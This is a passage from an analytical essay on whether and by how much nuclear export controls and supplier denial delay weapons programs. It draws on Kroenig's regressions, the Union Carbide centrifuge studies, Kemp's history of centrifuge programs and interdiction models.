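| All states, no adjustment | 3.323 (0.951) | 28 | 4 to 179 |
| All states, adjusted for other differences | 2.093 (0.641) | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| States with a weapons program, adjusted | 1.478 (0.694) | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 2.552 (1.029) | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The row for states with a weapons program is the relevant one for estimating delay. It covers 18 countries and 398 country-years and shows a 338% rise in risk. Suppliers tend to help governments that already want a bomb, so the ratio for all states partly reflects the recipients' ambitions. Comparing only states with programs removes some of that bias, but it may also remove some of the real effect of help, because an offer of a reprocessing plant might persuade a hesitant government to start a program.

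As a further check, Kroenig matched each assisted country-year with the most similar unassisted one and ran the Cox model on the resulting 280 country-years. Matching raised the share of unassisted country-years that came from states above the industrial threshold from 23% to 73%, while the share for assisted ones stayed at 75%. Kroenig reports that assistance raised the risk by more than 1,200% in this sample, although the printed coefficient implies about 1,180%. He concludes that estimates that ignore how suppliers choose recipients probably understate the effect of assistance.

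That conclusion is too strong, because matching can balance only what the data measure, and the data do not measure how badly a government wanted the bomb or how well it managed its scientists. Both of the smaller ratios also fall well within the interval for the matched estimate. Kroenig notes that methodologists disagree about how to use matching with data that follow the same countries over time, and he treats his matching analysis as an additional check.

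The measures of industry have a similar problem. The political scientist Scott Sagan criticizes quantitative studies for relying on broad indicators of industrial strength and experience with research reactors, rather than on whether a country has the specific facilities that make bomb material. Kroenig's assistance variable concerns those facilities, but his measure of what a country could do for itself is a threshold based on steel and electricity. Two countries on the same side of that threshold could differ greatly in their ability to build an enrichment plant, and the regression might attribute the difference to foreign help.

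The greatest weakness is the small number of cases. Statisticians often recommend about ten events for each variable in a model of this kind, and Kroenig's fullest models have nine variables and at most nine events. The result remains statistically significant if China, Israel or Pakistan is removed, but not if any two of them are, which Kroenig finds unsurprising because only one assisted acquisition is then left. The direction of the effect is credible, since a working reprocessing plant would almost certainly help a competent program. But the data are compatible both with assistance barely raising the yearly risk and with assistance multiplying it by 17.

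### From a hazard ratio to years

Converting a hazard ratio into years requires assuming a baseline for how the chance of success changes as a program ages. The simplest assumption is that the chance stays the same every year, which makes the average wait one divided by the yearly chance. The three assisted countries took an average of ten years from first assistance to a bomb, which corresponds to a 10% chance each year. Dividing that by the hazard ratio of 4.4 gives similar countries without help a 2.3% chance each year and an average wait of 44 years. On this assumption, denying help would delay a bomb by an average of 34 years.

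A baseline risk that rises with time describes a weapons program better than a constant one, which implies that a government is as likely to get its bomb in the first year, before it has built anything, as in the tenth. In the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to predict when machine parts will fail, a single number called the shape sets how the risk changes over time. A shape of 1 keeps the risk constant, while a shape of 3 makes it grow with the square of the program's age, so it is four times as high in year ten as in year five.

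When the risk rises over time, a low-risk program eventually reaches the same level of risk as a high-risk one, only later. The difference in years is therefore smaller than the difference in risk. For a Weibull baseline the relation is exact:

years without help = years with help × (hazard ratio)^(1/shape)

With a shape of 3, the multiplier is the cube root of 4.4, or 1.64. Ten years become about 16, so the delay is six years instead of 34.

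| Assumed shape | Years with help | Years without help | Delay | Delay at the ends of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 10 | 44 | 34 | 1 to 161 |
| 2 | 10 | 21 | 11 | Under 1 to 31 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 6 | Under 1 to 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 3 | Under 1 to 8 |

Every row uses the same regression result. Switching between plausible-looking baselines changes the central estimate from three years to 34, and neither the Cox model nor Kroenig's data can show which baseline is right. Kroenig also ran the model with a Weibull baseline and reports virtually identical coefficients, but the article does not give the estimated shape parameter. The three assisted countries took six, eight and 16 years, a variation that would fit a shape parameter of about 2. Three durations are too few to establish this, and they all come from programs that succeeded.

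The ten-year starting point is also an assumption, and it is probably too low because it leaves out recipients that never got a bomb, such as Iraq and Brazil. If risk were constant, the right starting point would be the number of program-years per bomb, which was 25 for the assisted years on Hymans's list. Multiplying that by 4.4 gives 110 years without help. This is too long to be a credible estimate of how far suppliers can delay a bomb, and it is a sign that the constant-risk assumption is wrong.

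The estimate for Pakistan may err in the other direction. Kroenig counts from 1974, based on French help with a reprocessing plant. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reports that France agreed to cancel the plant and told Pakistan so in March 1977, after which Pakistan pursued enrichment instead. The Chinese transfers that Kroenig considers decisive began in 1981. Counting from then gives Pakistan nine years instead of 16, lowers the assisted average to less than eight, and reduces the delay with a shape of 3 from six years to five.

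Because the ratio multiplies a program's length, denial should delay a slow country by more years than a fast one. The six countries that succeeded without help took just under six years on average. With a shape parameter of 3, help would have shortened that by only about two years, to three and a half. A single estimate of the delay from denial would therefore be too high for a rich industrial country and too low for a poor one.

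The estimated chance of producing a bomb within ten years depends less on the baseline than the estimated delay does, which is 34 years under one baseline and six under the other. With a constant risk, the ten-year chance is 63% for an assisted program and 20% for an unassisted one. With a shape of 3, the chances are 51% and 15%. Kroenig's result is therefore more useful to a supplier that mainly wants to know whether a country will have a bomb within a decade than to one that wants to know the average delay. Over 20 years, however, the estimates for an unassisted program differ widely, at 37% with a constant risk and 73% with a shape of 3.

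### When foreign help slows a program

Kroenig gives four reasons why outside help should let a state build a bomb sooner. A proven design lets scientists skip stages of research, experienced advisers reduce trial and error, imports can cost less than domestic development, and a quick transfer leaves other governments less time to object. Alexander Montgomery disputed this in a 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, on cases in which assistance impedes a nuclear program. In a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he argued that the governments that seek help are often the ones least able to use it, so the net effect may be small or nonexistent.

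A supplier can provide drawings and parts, but running a plant also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The buyer also needs suitable materials, precision workshops and managers who can coordinate them. Importing technology without these can leave a country committed to a method that is too hard for it.

Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's centrifuge. Khan took the plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company that had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to build this one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete. Countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

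If the simpler machine would have worked as well, the stolen plans delayed that part of Pakistan's program by about four years. But the comparison covers only the centrifuge. Pakistan later received highly enriched uranium and a bomb design from China, and Kroenig reports that Chinese technicians stayed at its enrichment plant until it was fully operational. Those technicians could supply the tacit knowledge that Khan's drawings lacked, as French training did for Israel's scientists. Libya and Iran bought used parts and weak designs from Khan's network but got little of the expertise they needed. Help from a committed government may therefore speed up a program while help from a black-market dealer sometimes slows it, which would make each side of this dispute right about a different kind of transfer.

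Kroenig's regression could not have revealed such a pattern because it multiplies the yearly risk by the same factor for every recipient, whatever the recipient's ability to use the help. An average ratio of 4.4 could therefore combine a very large effect in China or Israel with none in Libya. Testing Montgomery's argument would require estimating separate effects for well-run and badly run programs, and three assisted acquisitions are too few for that.

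North Korea's case shows another problem with counting any past help as assistance. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, after receiving help from Pakistan. If Kroenig's data had continued beyond 2000, this would have counted as a fourth assisted acquisition and strengthened the result. But Montgomery points out that the 2006 device used plutonium, while Khan's network had supplied technology for enriching uranium. The help probably let North Korea build a larger stockpile without bringing its first test forward.

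Foreign help can also expose a program. Khan's customers all used similar parts, which gave intelligence agencies a recognizable set of purchases to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and in 2003 they followed centrifuge parts from the factory to a ship called the BBC China. Knowledge of the design later helped sabotage Iran's enrichment plant. Montgomery counts all this in the net effect of the transfers, and on that basis he judges the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. That judgment depends on good intelligence, because if no foreign agency had been watching the supplier, a buyer would have had the same technical problems but less outside interference.

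### Civilian nuclear aid

Kroenig also tested help with reactors, which does not count as sensitive assistance, and found that recipients were less likely to acquire a bomb. The result was statistically significant in some versions of the model. He suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain this, since countries that join it give up nuclear weapons and can get help with peaceful nuclear energy.

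Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. The two studies measured assistance differently. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received help building a reactor, while Fuhrmann studied agreements that could also cover materials and know-how. A country with many agreements may have trained far more engineers than a country with one imported reactor.

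Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. Its technical cooperation program is open to most countries and is the most widely available source of nuclear help. Using data on projects since 1972, they found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Because they studied the decision to pursue a bomb, the finding does not show that the aid sped up any program.

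The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that people overstate the connection between civilian energy and weapons. Power reactors give a country useful skills, but they also attract inspectors and make it more dependent on foreign fuel and equipment, so it has more to lose if it is caught seeking weapons. Rebecca Davis Gibbons similarly argues in *Supply to Deny* that research on the dangers of assistance has obscured how nuclear supply can support nonproliferation. A supplier can attach conditions to a sale and threaten to stop deliveries, which gives it leverage that a government with no sales to the country lacks.

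These studies bear on how broad a supplier's embargo should be. If Fuhrmann is right, an embargo limited to enrichment and reprocessing plants lets a country go on training people who could later build its own plants, but extending the embargo to power reactors would, if Miller and Gibbons are right, remove one of the suppliers' main sources of influence. None of the studies estimates the delay in years, and they disagree mostly about whether a country starts a program.

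### Programs that never began

Studying only the programs that exist also introduces a selection effect. In *Stopping the Bomb*, a book on American nonproliferation policy, Miller argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring countries from starting weapons programs. Leaders who expect sanctions to hurt them do not start, so their countries never appear in a list of programs. Those who start anyway are mainly the ones who can withstand sanctions, which makes sanctions look ineffective.

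Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear bomb in a decade when nobody threatens sanctions. All ten start a program, and five succeed. In the next decade, another ten consider it, but the United States now threatens sanctions. The six that depend most on American trade and aid decide not to start. The other four go ahead, and two succeed. An analyst who looked only at programs would see a 50% success rate in both decades and conclude that the threat had failed, although the number of new nuclear powers had fallen from five to two.

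In Miller's theory, a threat of sanctions works only if it is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States. A threat is credible if Congress has passed a law requiring sanctions or the United States has already imposed them. American threats have been credible since the late 1970s, so he expects fewer new programs after that, especially among dependent states, but little success in stopping programs already under way. He tests these expectations statistically and with case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran.

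Most of the reviewers in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) found the evidence on sanctions in Miller's book convincing. One reviewer, Fuhrmann, wrote that the book implies there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today without American policy. Coe accepted that sanctions work but thought Miller neglected the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to help the United States stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If Soviet pressure also discouraged new programs, American sanctions were only part of the cause.

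In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) compared nonproliferation policies from 1945 to 2012 and found that some of the most prominent coercive policies carried the greatest risk of making matters worse, while offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects. This contradicts Miller less than it might seem to, because a punishment can make a government already committed to a bomb more determined and still discourage other governments that are watching.

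States that considered building a bomb and decided against it are the natural cases for studying deterrence, but their motives are hard to separate. Dalton (2026) calls efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons remarkably effective and names Italy and Sweden among the countries that eventually set aside their nuclear ambitions. Those efforts included trade restrictions, but also new international institutions, stronger alliances and domestic laws. A country that gave up because an ally promised to defend it would look the same in the data as one that gave up because it expected sanctions.

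Miller's argument concerns sanctions, but the same reasoning applies to supplier denial. A government that expects every supplier to refuse may decide that a program is not worth starting. Estimates of delay cannot include such a program because it has no start date or milestones. They could therefore understate the effect of denial, perhaps by a great deal, because they omit the cases in which it worked best.

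Selection can also change the average length of the programs that remain. States with strong ties to the American economy were often richer and better at engineering than isolated ones. If the threat of sanctions kept these states from starting programs, the programs that did start after the late 1970s would have been slower on average even if nothing had delayed them. This could explain part of the increase in program length on Hymans's chart. Selection could also have shortened the average, since governments willing to accept heavy sanctions might work harder to finish.

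### When did supplier controls begin?

Comparing the periods before and after controls began avoids some of these problems, but it requires a start date. Studies usually use the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the Carnegie Endowment places after India's 1974 test. Stewart argues from British archives that the group was incomplete in the 1970s and became a working system of control only in the 1990s.

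At meetings between 1975 and 1977, suppliers agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would export only if the IAEA could inspect their use, and promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They published these rules in February 1978. The full group met in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991.

Two large gaps remained. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted to supply only countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just those using imported goods. France refused, partly because its foreign policy since Charles de Gaulle had opposed rules that discriminated between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The group also failed to agree on controls for dual-use goods, which officials at the time called "grey areas."

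In 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control electric motors and are also used in ordinary factories. Certain high-frequency models can drive centrifuges. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was not holding meetings where Britain could raise the matter, so Britain asked other manufacturers to stop selling to Pakistan, decided in 1978 to put inverters under its own export controls, and approached other governments one by one. Controls on such goods spread slowly and unevenly through the 1980s. The group adopted a dual-use list and a requirement for inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret program.

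The choice of date changes the result of a before-and-after test. The table divides the years of work in Hymans's 17 programs into three periods.

| Period | State of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Program-years | Bombs | Program-years per bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1974 | Did not exist | 68 | 7 | 10 |
| 1975 to 1991 | Partial rules, no full meetings from 1978 to 1990 | 91 | 2 | 46 |
| From 1992 | Dual-use list and full inspections | 53 | 1 | 53 |

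Dating controls to 1975 gives a rise from 10 to 48 program-years for each bomb, almost a fivefold increase. Dating them to 1992 gives a rise from 18 to 53, or threefold. Even this smaller increase is misleading, because the figure of 18 averages the quick early programs with the slow ones of 1975 to 1991. Success was already rare before the group completed its rules, and it became only slightly rarer afterwards.

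If Stewart's date is right, most of the slowdown happened before the group worked properly. That is consistent with Hymans's view that something other than suppliers was responsible. But the partial rules of the 1970s may have done more than Stewart's description suggests, or pressure outside the group may have mattered more than the group did. France, for example, cancelled its reprocessing plant for Pakistan after a separate American campaign. The numbers are also too small to show that the 1992 rules had no effect, since one more bomb since then would have halved the last figure in the table, to 27.

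Neither date isolates supplier controls from other changes. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Julia Macdonald notes that American sanctions and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both appeared in the mid-1970s. In the early 1990s, the Soviet Union collapsed, international inspectors dismantled Iraq's program, and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Gheorghe argues that suppliers restrain themselves best when one power dominates the international system, as the United States did after 1991. If so, the same change in world politics made the controls stricter and gave the United States more power to press governments in other ways.

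An analyst could learn more by comparing goods than by comparing periods. Suppliers restricted complete reprocessing plants from the late 1970s but left many dual-use parts uncontrolled until 1992. If controls slow programs, work that depended on complete plants should have slowed first. Pakistan fits this pattern, since it lost its French plant and turned to centrifuges, which it could build from parts that were not on any international control list. But when a country switches routes, the delay to its bomb is how much later the new route finishes than the original would have, and a count of refused exports does not measure that.

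Koch (2019) studies the secondary effects of supply-side controls in *Frustration and Delay*. In her later work, she treats a weapons program as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back rather than a single commitment. A delay gives leaders more occasions to turn back, so even a modest delay can sometimes lead them to abandon the program.

Hymans's timelines allow a rough estimate of how often this might happen. Six of the 17 programs ended without a bomb, all of them after 1975, during 144 program-years of work. At that rate of about 4% a year, a program delayed five years by controls would have roughly a 19% chance of ending during the extra time. The figure probably overstates how often leaders change their minds, because war ended Iraq's program and an Israeli air strike ended Syria's. Even so, it suggests that an estimate of average delay leaves out a benefit suppliers care about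 more, the chance that a program ends without a bomb.

Controls can also have harmful side effects. In the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire*, Stephen Herzog describes Daniel Salisbury's finding that blanket technology restrictions often strengthen illicit procurement networks. Pakistan needed such a network because it could not make enough centrifuge parts at home, and Khan then used it to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. A full account of what denying Pakistan technology achieved would have to subtract any time the network saved these later customers.

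## Engineering estimates of how long a program needs

Timelines and regressions both depend on a small number of past programs. Engineers can make an estimate without any, by planning a weapons program as they would plan a factory. They list the tasks, estimate how long each will take, work out which tasks have to wait for others, and add up the longest chain of dependent tasks. This chain is the critical path, and the project cannot finish before it does. Doing the exercise twice, once with foreign help and once without, gives an estimate of delay:

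delay = longest chain without help − longest chain with help

Suppose a country needs an enrichment plant, which takes six years, and a weapon design, which takes four. Separate teams work on them at the same time, so the country has a bomb after six years. The design team could finish two years late without delaying the bomb, and engineers call this spare time slack.

| Setback | Plant ready | Design ready | Bomb ready | Delay |
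|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | Year 4 | Year 6 | None |
| 3 years to the design | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| 3 years to the plant | Year 9 | Year 4 | Year 9 | 3 years |
| 3 years to each | Year 9 | Year 7 | Year 9 | 3 years |

A three-year setback to the design uses up the slack and makes the bomb one year late, while the same setback to the plant makes it three years late. In the last row, suppliers' refusals set the two teams back a combined six years, but the bomb is only three years late. To calculate the delay, an analyst therefore needs the plan of the whole project as well as the time the country took to replace each refused purchase.

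### The Union Carbide studies

In February 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, asked its contractor Union Carbide how easily other countries could make bombs with gas centrifuges. The company reported back 11 days after the first request. *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960) describes a plan for a plant that could produce 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one weapon.

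They first estimated how long the work would take in the United States. A plant to turn uranium ore into gas would take 18 months to build, the centrifuge plant three years, and a workshop to turn the enriched gas into metal bomb parts one year. All three could be built at the same time, so construction would take three years. The first weapon would follow about a year later, four years after the start. Under this plan, a one-year delay in supplying the ore-processing equipment would not delay the weapon.

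To convert the American schedule into schedules for other countries, the engineers used an index of industrial strength:

relative industrial capability = √(S × L)

S compares the country's total consumption of steel and electricity with that of the United States, and L compares its consumption per person. The engineers then looked at how long industrial projects had taken in countries with different scores. This gave construction times of 3.9 years for advanced countries such as West Germany and Sweden, 5.4 for intermediate ones such as Brazil and Israel, and 7.2 for the least industrial, such as Egypt and Cuba. These are 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 times the American construction time. Adding a year for the first weapon and rounding gives the study's estimates of 5, 6.5 and 8 years.

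The three-year gap between the first and last of these figures measures the difference between strong and weak industry, so it does not estimate how much delay supplier denial would cause. The study assumed that any country could buy a prototype centrifuge to copy, and that the least industrialized countries would also buy finished machines and hire foreign advisers. Their eight-year estimate therefore already includes a great deal of help. The conversion from American conditions was also rough, and in its covering letter the company claimed "no special qualifications" for making it.

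Four years later, after Union Carbide had built and run centrifuges itself, *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) estimated how long each class of country would need with and without knowledge of the details of the current American machine. Censors removed most of these figures from the public copy, but the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) repeated them in a summary for the White House.

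| Class of country | Examples given in 1965 | 1960 estimate | 1964, with US knowledge | 1964, without it | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 years | 5 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel, India | 6.5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 5 years |
| Least industrial | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 years | 9 years | No unaided route | No upper limit |

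An overview by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives nine years instead of 12 for intermediate countries without American knowledge, which would cut the implied delay from five years to two. But the Commission's summary gives "about 12 years," and a passage left uncensored in the 1964 study supports that figure. In that passage, Levin and colleagues add four to five years for an intermediate country that has to develop the centrifuge on its own, and two to three years for an advanced one.

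The implied delays are estimates of the effect of keeping the design secret, because the two columns differ only in whether a country has the design. An advanced country could make or discreetly buy everything else it needed, so three years is also a fair estimate of the delay from a complete embargo. An intermediate country would still have to import material for the spinning rotors, high-frequency power supplies, control equipment and instruments for measuring enrichment. According to the study, it would probably spread these orders among many sellers to avoid notice. If the sellers refused, the delay would be longer than five years, but the study does not estimate how much longer.

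The least industrialized countries would need foreign advisers and would have to import finished centrifuges and almost all the supporting equipment. A complete embargo would delay their programs indefinitely, at least until their own industry grew.

The estimates in the 1964 study also depend heavily on the milestone. With the centrifuge the United States already had, an advanced country would need 2.6 years to build the small plant, which could supply one bomb a year, and 8.6 years to build one that could supply ten. With the much better machines that American engineers hoped to develop, the times would fall to 2.2 and 2.4 years. The better design would save about five months on the small plant but more than six years on the large one. The Commission expected either plant, using the existing machine, to yield material for a first bomb within five years. Denying a country the better machine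 could therefore delay a large arsenal by years but barely change the date of the first bomb.

### Who had to keep the secret

The estimates of three and five years assume that no other advanced country shares what it knows. The United States could not ensure this alone, since West Germany probably had the largest centrifuge program outside the communist countries and had done its early work openly. By 1965 West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had agreed to classify their research. The arrangement was voluntary, and the Atomic Energy Commission reported strong resistance to making it formal, particularly from the Germans.

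The basic design was already public. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012) recounts that the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe had helped build a reliable centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. He reproduced it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s, in work that seems to have been unclassified. American officials began trying to restrict the technology in 1960. Union Carbide's engineers thought the published version was too weak to be practical, because even the small plant would need 19,800 centrifuges. The secret the United States still had to protect was a set of improvements.

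Refusing a sale can delay a purchase without delaying a bomb, as happened with Brazil. In 1954, according to another collection from the National Security Archive (2015), the United States prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil. Three German machines reached São Paulo in 1958, so the ban delayed them by about four years if they would otherwise have arrived in 1954. But Brazil had no weapons project. It used the centrifuges for research and training, and by 1964 the only separation results it had published were for argon.

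### Comparing the estimates with events

Union Carbide's experience suggests that a skilled team can develop a centrifuge quickly. The National Security Archive, drawing on a history by Kemp, reports that a team of no more than 15 people solved the technical difficulties within 15 months. They learned to make every component themselves and ran a cascade, a set of connected centrifuges that enriches uranium in stages, at 80% efficiency. In 1960, Levin and colleagues had seen no sign that anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges.

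This is faster than the two to three years that the 1964 study estimated an advanced country would need just to develop the machine. But the team started from Zippe's design and belonged to an organization that already enriched uranium by another method, so its speed is better evidence about programs with help than about programs without it. The test cascade also had only 35 machines in 1964, while the plants in the 1960 study needed 1,200 or 2,400. The 15 months are therefore evidence about how long development takes, but they do not test the estimates for building a full plant.

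By contrast, an American centrifuge program failed during the Second World War. Jesse Beams led the research at the University of Virginia, and in 1941 his project received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method that later supplied much of America's enriched uranium. His centrifuges never worked well enough, and the bomb project dropped them in 1944.

The later solution was fairly simple. Wellerstein lists three main changes: letting the rotor spin on the tip of a needle, holding it loosely so that it could find its own balance, and driving it with electromagnetic fields. Kemp found that the engineering behind them dated mostly from around 1900. The country with the world's largest industry had failed to solve a problem that other engineers later solved with old methods. An index based on steel and electricity could not have predicted that failure. The time a country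 needs to develop a machine without help is much harder to forecast than the time it needs to build a plant from a proven design, and this makes the estimated delay more uncertain.

The Commission's figures leave out the time needed to design the bomb, on the grounds that a country could do this while building the plant. An experiment at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory supports that choice. Starting in 1964, a handful of young physicists tried to design a bomb using only published sources. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025) reports that they produced a credible design in three years. A paper design still falls short of a working weapon, but an advanced country would need five years to produce its uranium with American knowledge and eight without it. That would leave two or five years, respectively, to turn the design into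 a weapon.

The estimates for whole programs are harder to test, because several of the early nuclear powers used plutonium for their first bombs and many later programs had foreign help. Two of the Commission's intermediate countries, Yugoslavia and Brazil, gave up after 13 and 12 years respectively, by Hymans's timelines. That is about as long as such a country would need without American knowledge, according to the 1964 study. Neither case contradicts the estimate, which Levin and colleagues described as a minimum, but both illustrate that real programs usually take longer than a well-planned schedule.

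Optimistic schedules do not always make the estimated delay too short. The advanced country is estimated to need five years with help and eight without, a delay of three years. If political interference adds four years in both cases, the totals become nine and 12 years and the delay is still three. If everything takes twice as long as planned, the totals become ten and 16 years and the delay doubles to six.

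### Kemp's history of centrifuge programs

Half a century after the Union Carbide engineers forecast what other countries might do, Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programs. According to MIT News, he interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that access to technology had once been a real barrier but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuge needed for a bomb had stayed the same, but the tools for making it had gone from the most advanced available to ordinary.

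Nextgov's *Expert* reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and modest technical means, which many developing countries could now match. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, summarizes the record slightly differently in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, saying that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help.

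Kemp describes a much smaller program than Union Carbide did. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his article on the kind of centrifuge plant that became possible by the 1960s. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, it would fit in a school cafeteria, and it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, powered by a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. For the same output using the existing American machine, the 1964 study estimated that an advanced country would need 860 construction workers at the peak, 309 operating staff and $31 million at the prices of the time. Its estimates for machines still to be developed were much closer to Kemp's, with as few as 66 operating staff and a cost of under $7 million.

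Kemp's history also suggests a shorter delay than the 1964 study did. As Montgomery's essay reported, countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Getting a working design from a supplier can't save more time than developing one would have taken, so it would have saved these countries at most two years on average. Union Carbide's engineers had estimated that a design would save about three years for an advanced country and five for an intermediate one.

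Two years is probably too low for a poor country, however. The average comes from countries that succeeded. MIT News names Italy and Sweden as countries that had centrifuge technology but did not go on to build bombs, and both were in the Commission's advanced class. Their records are little help in estimating how long a country like Peru would have taken.

Kemp extends his conclusion to nearly all states because industry has spread since the 1960s. The old index doesn't reflect this change, since it compares each country with the United States in the same year. A country whose steel and electricity use grew at the American rate would keep the same score, even though a 1960s centrifuge had become much easier for it to make. If Kemp is right, many countries that would once have needed 12 years could now follow something like the advanced schedule of eight or less, and withholding the basic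 design would delay them by less than five years. Kemp cites formerly secret American and British government studies in support. The 1964 study fits his argument well for advanced countries, but it gave the least industrial ones no chance of developing a centrifuge alone, so his argument about them depends on the spread of industry since then.

### What controls can still do

Kemp doesn't want to abolish export controls, and Nextgov reports that he still sees a use for them against routes to a bomb other than centrifuges. Jenkins, a sympathetic reader who wrote the main reply to Kemp's article, stresses that controls force a country to develop centrifuges for itself and spend time on the faults that follow, and that they make high-performance machines harder to build. These effects delay a program rather than prevent it.

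Advanced centrifuges save far more time on a large plant than on a small one, so a government should expect controls on them to do less to delay a neighbor's first test than to slow the growth of its arsenal.

Kemp thinks some states, certainly Libya and possibly Iraq, failed because their own institutions could not run a research program, and that barriers to technology can make such problems worse. On this view, denying technology delays badly run programs most, whereas Hymans expects it to delay them little. Libya's unopened crates support Hymans's view, but its black-market suppliers sent few experts, so its failure does not show what it would have achieved with a complete plant and foreign staff.

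Most of the countries in Kemp's history never built a bomb, even though they had the hardest part of the technology within reach. Italy and Sweden never made the political decision to build one, so a year's delay in getting better centrifuges would not have delayed a bomb. Jenkins credits much of this restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He counts only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining it, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon.

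### When both sides can change their plans

When a supplier refuses to sell, a program's managers can pay for faster work or change methods, which a simple schedule does not account for. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California built models that do. *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon* (Skroch, 2004) sets out a detailed project plan for a first fission weapon, with alternative routes to some of the main milestones and the option of speeding up critical tasks. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a contest between a "proliferator," who wants a first small batch of weapons as soon as possible, and an "interdictor," who wants to delay it.

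The interdictor has limited resources and must choose which tasks to delay. The proliferator then finds the quickest remaining plan. A computer searches for the choice of delays that makes this plan take as long as possible, so the result is the largest delay achievable with those resources. It is not a forecast of what ordinary export controls will achieve, because the officials who write them may know little about the project and have to write rules for whole categories of goods.

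To see how such a contest works, suppose the country in the earlier example has a second route. It can build its enrichment plant in six years or make plutonium with a reactor in eight, and the weapon design takes four years either way. Suppliers can impose three years of setbacks in total, and the government knows where they will fall before it picks a route.

| Where the three years fall | Plant ready | Reactor route ready | Design ready | Bomb ready | Delay |
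|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the design | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 7 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| All on the plant | Year 9 | Year 8 | Year 4 | Year 8 | 2 years |
| 2.5 on the plant, 0.5 on the reactor | Year 8.5 | Year 8.5 | Year 4 | Year 8.5 | 2.5 years |

Three years of trouble at the plant delay the bomb by three years if there is no reactor, but by only two if the government can switch to the reactor route. Suppliers do best by dividing their interference so that both routes take equally long, but this still delays the bomb by only two and a half years.

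Export controls would be even more effective if both routes led to a final task, such as assembling the weapon, that could not begin until everything else was ready. A three-year setback in that task would delay the bomb by three years whichever route the country had chosen. Such shared tasks are the best targets for an embargo, provided the country cannot do the work early or buy what it needs in advance.

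A program can also recover lost time by working faster, but only if it was not already working as fast as its money and staff allowed.

These examples treat the length of each task as known. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, study a version in which task lengths are uncertain and the two sides care about the expected length of the project. Uncertainty can make it worthwhile to interfere with a task that has slack on average. Suppose the design in the first example is equally likely to need two years or six. The average is still four, and the plant still takes six. If suppliers add one year to the design, the bomb is on time in the two-year case and a year late in the six-year case, so the expected delay is half a year, whereas a schedule based on averages would show none.

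The critical path also changes as a program advances. A country with a civilian enrichment industry has already done the work that takes longest in the Union Carbide schedules. Levin and colleagues warned in 1964 that a workable centrifuge process gives a country the ability to make nuclear weapons, whatever the process was originally for. If a country with such an industry decided to build a bomb, refusing to sell it more centrifuges might not delay its first bomb at all. Weapon design, which had years of slack while the enrichment plant was unfinished, could then determine when the bomb is finished.

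## Declassified intelligence forecasts

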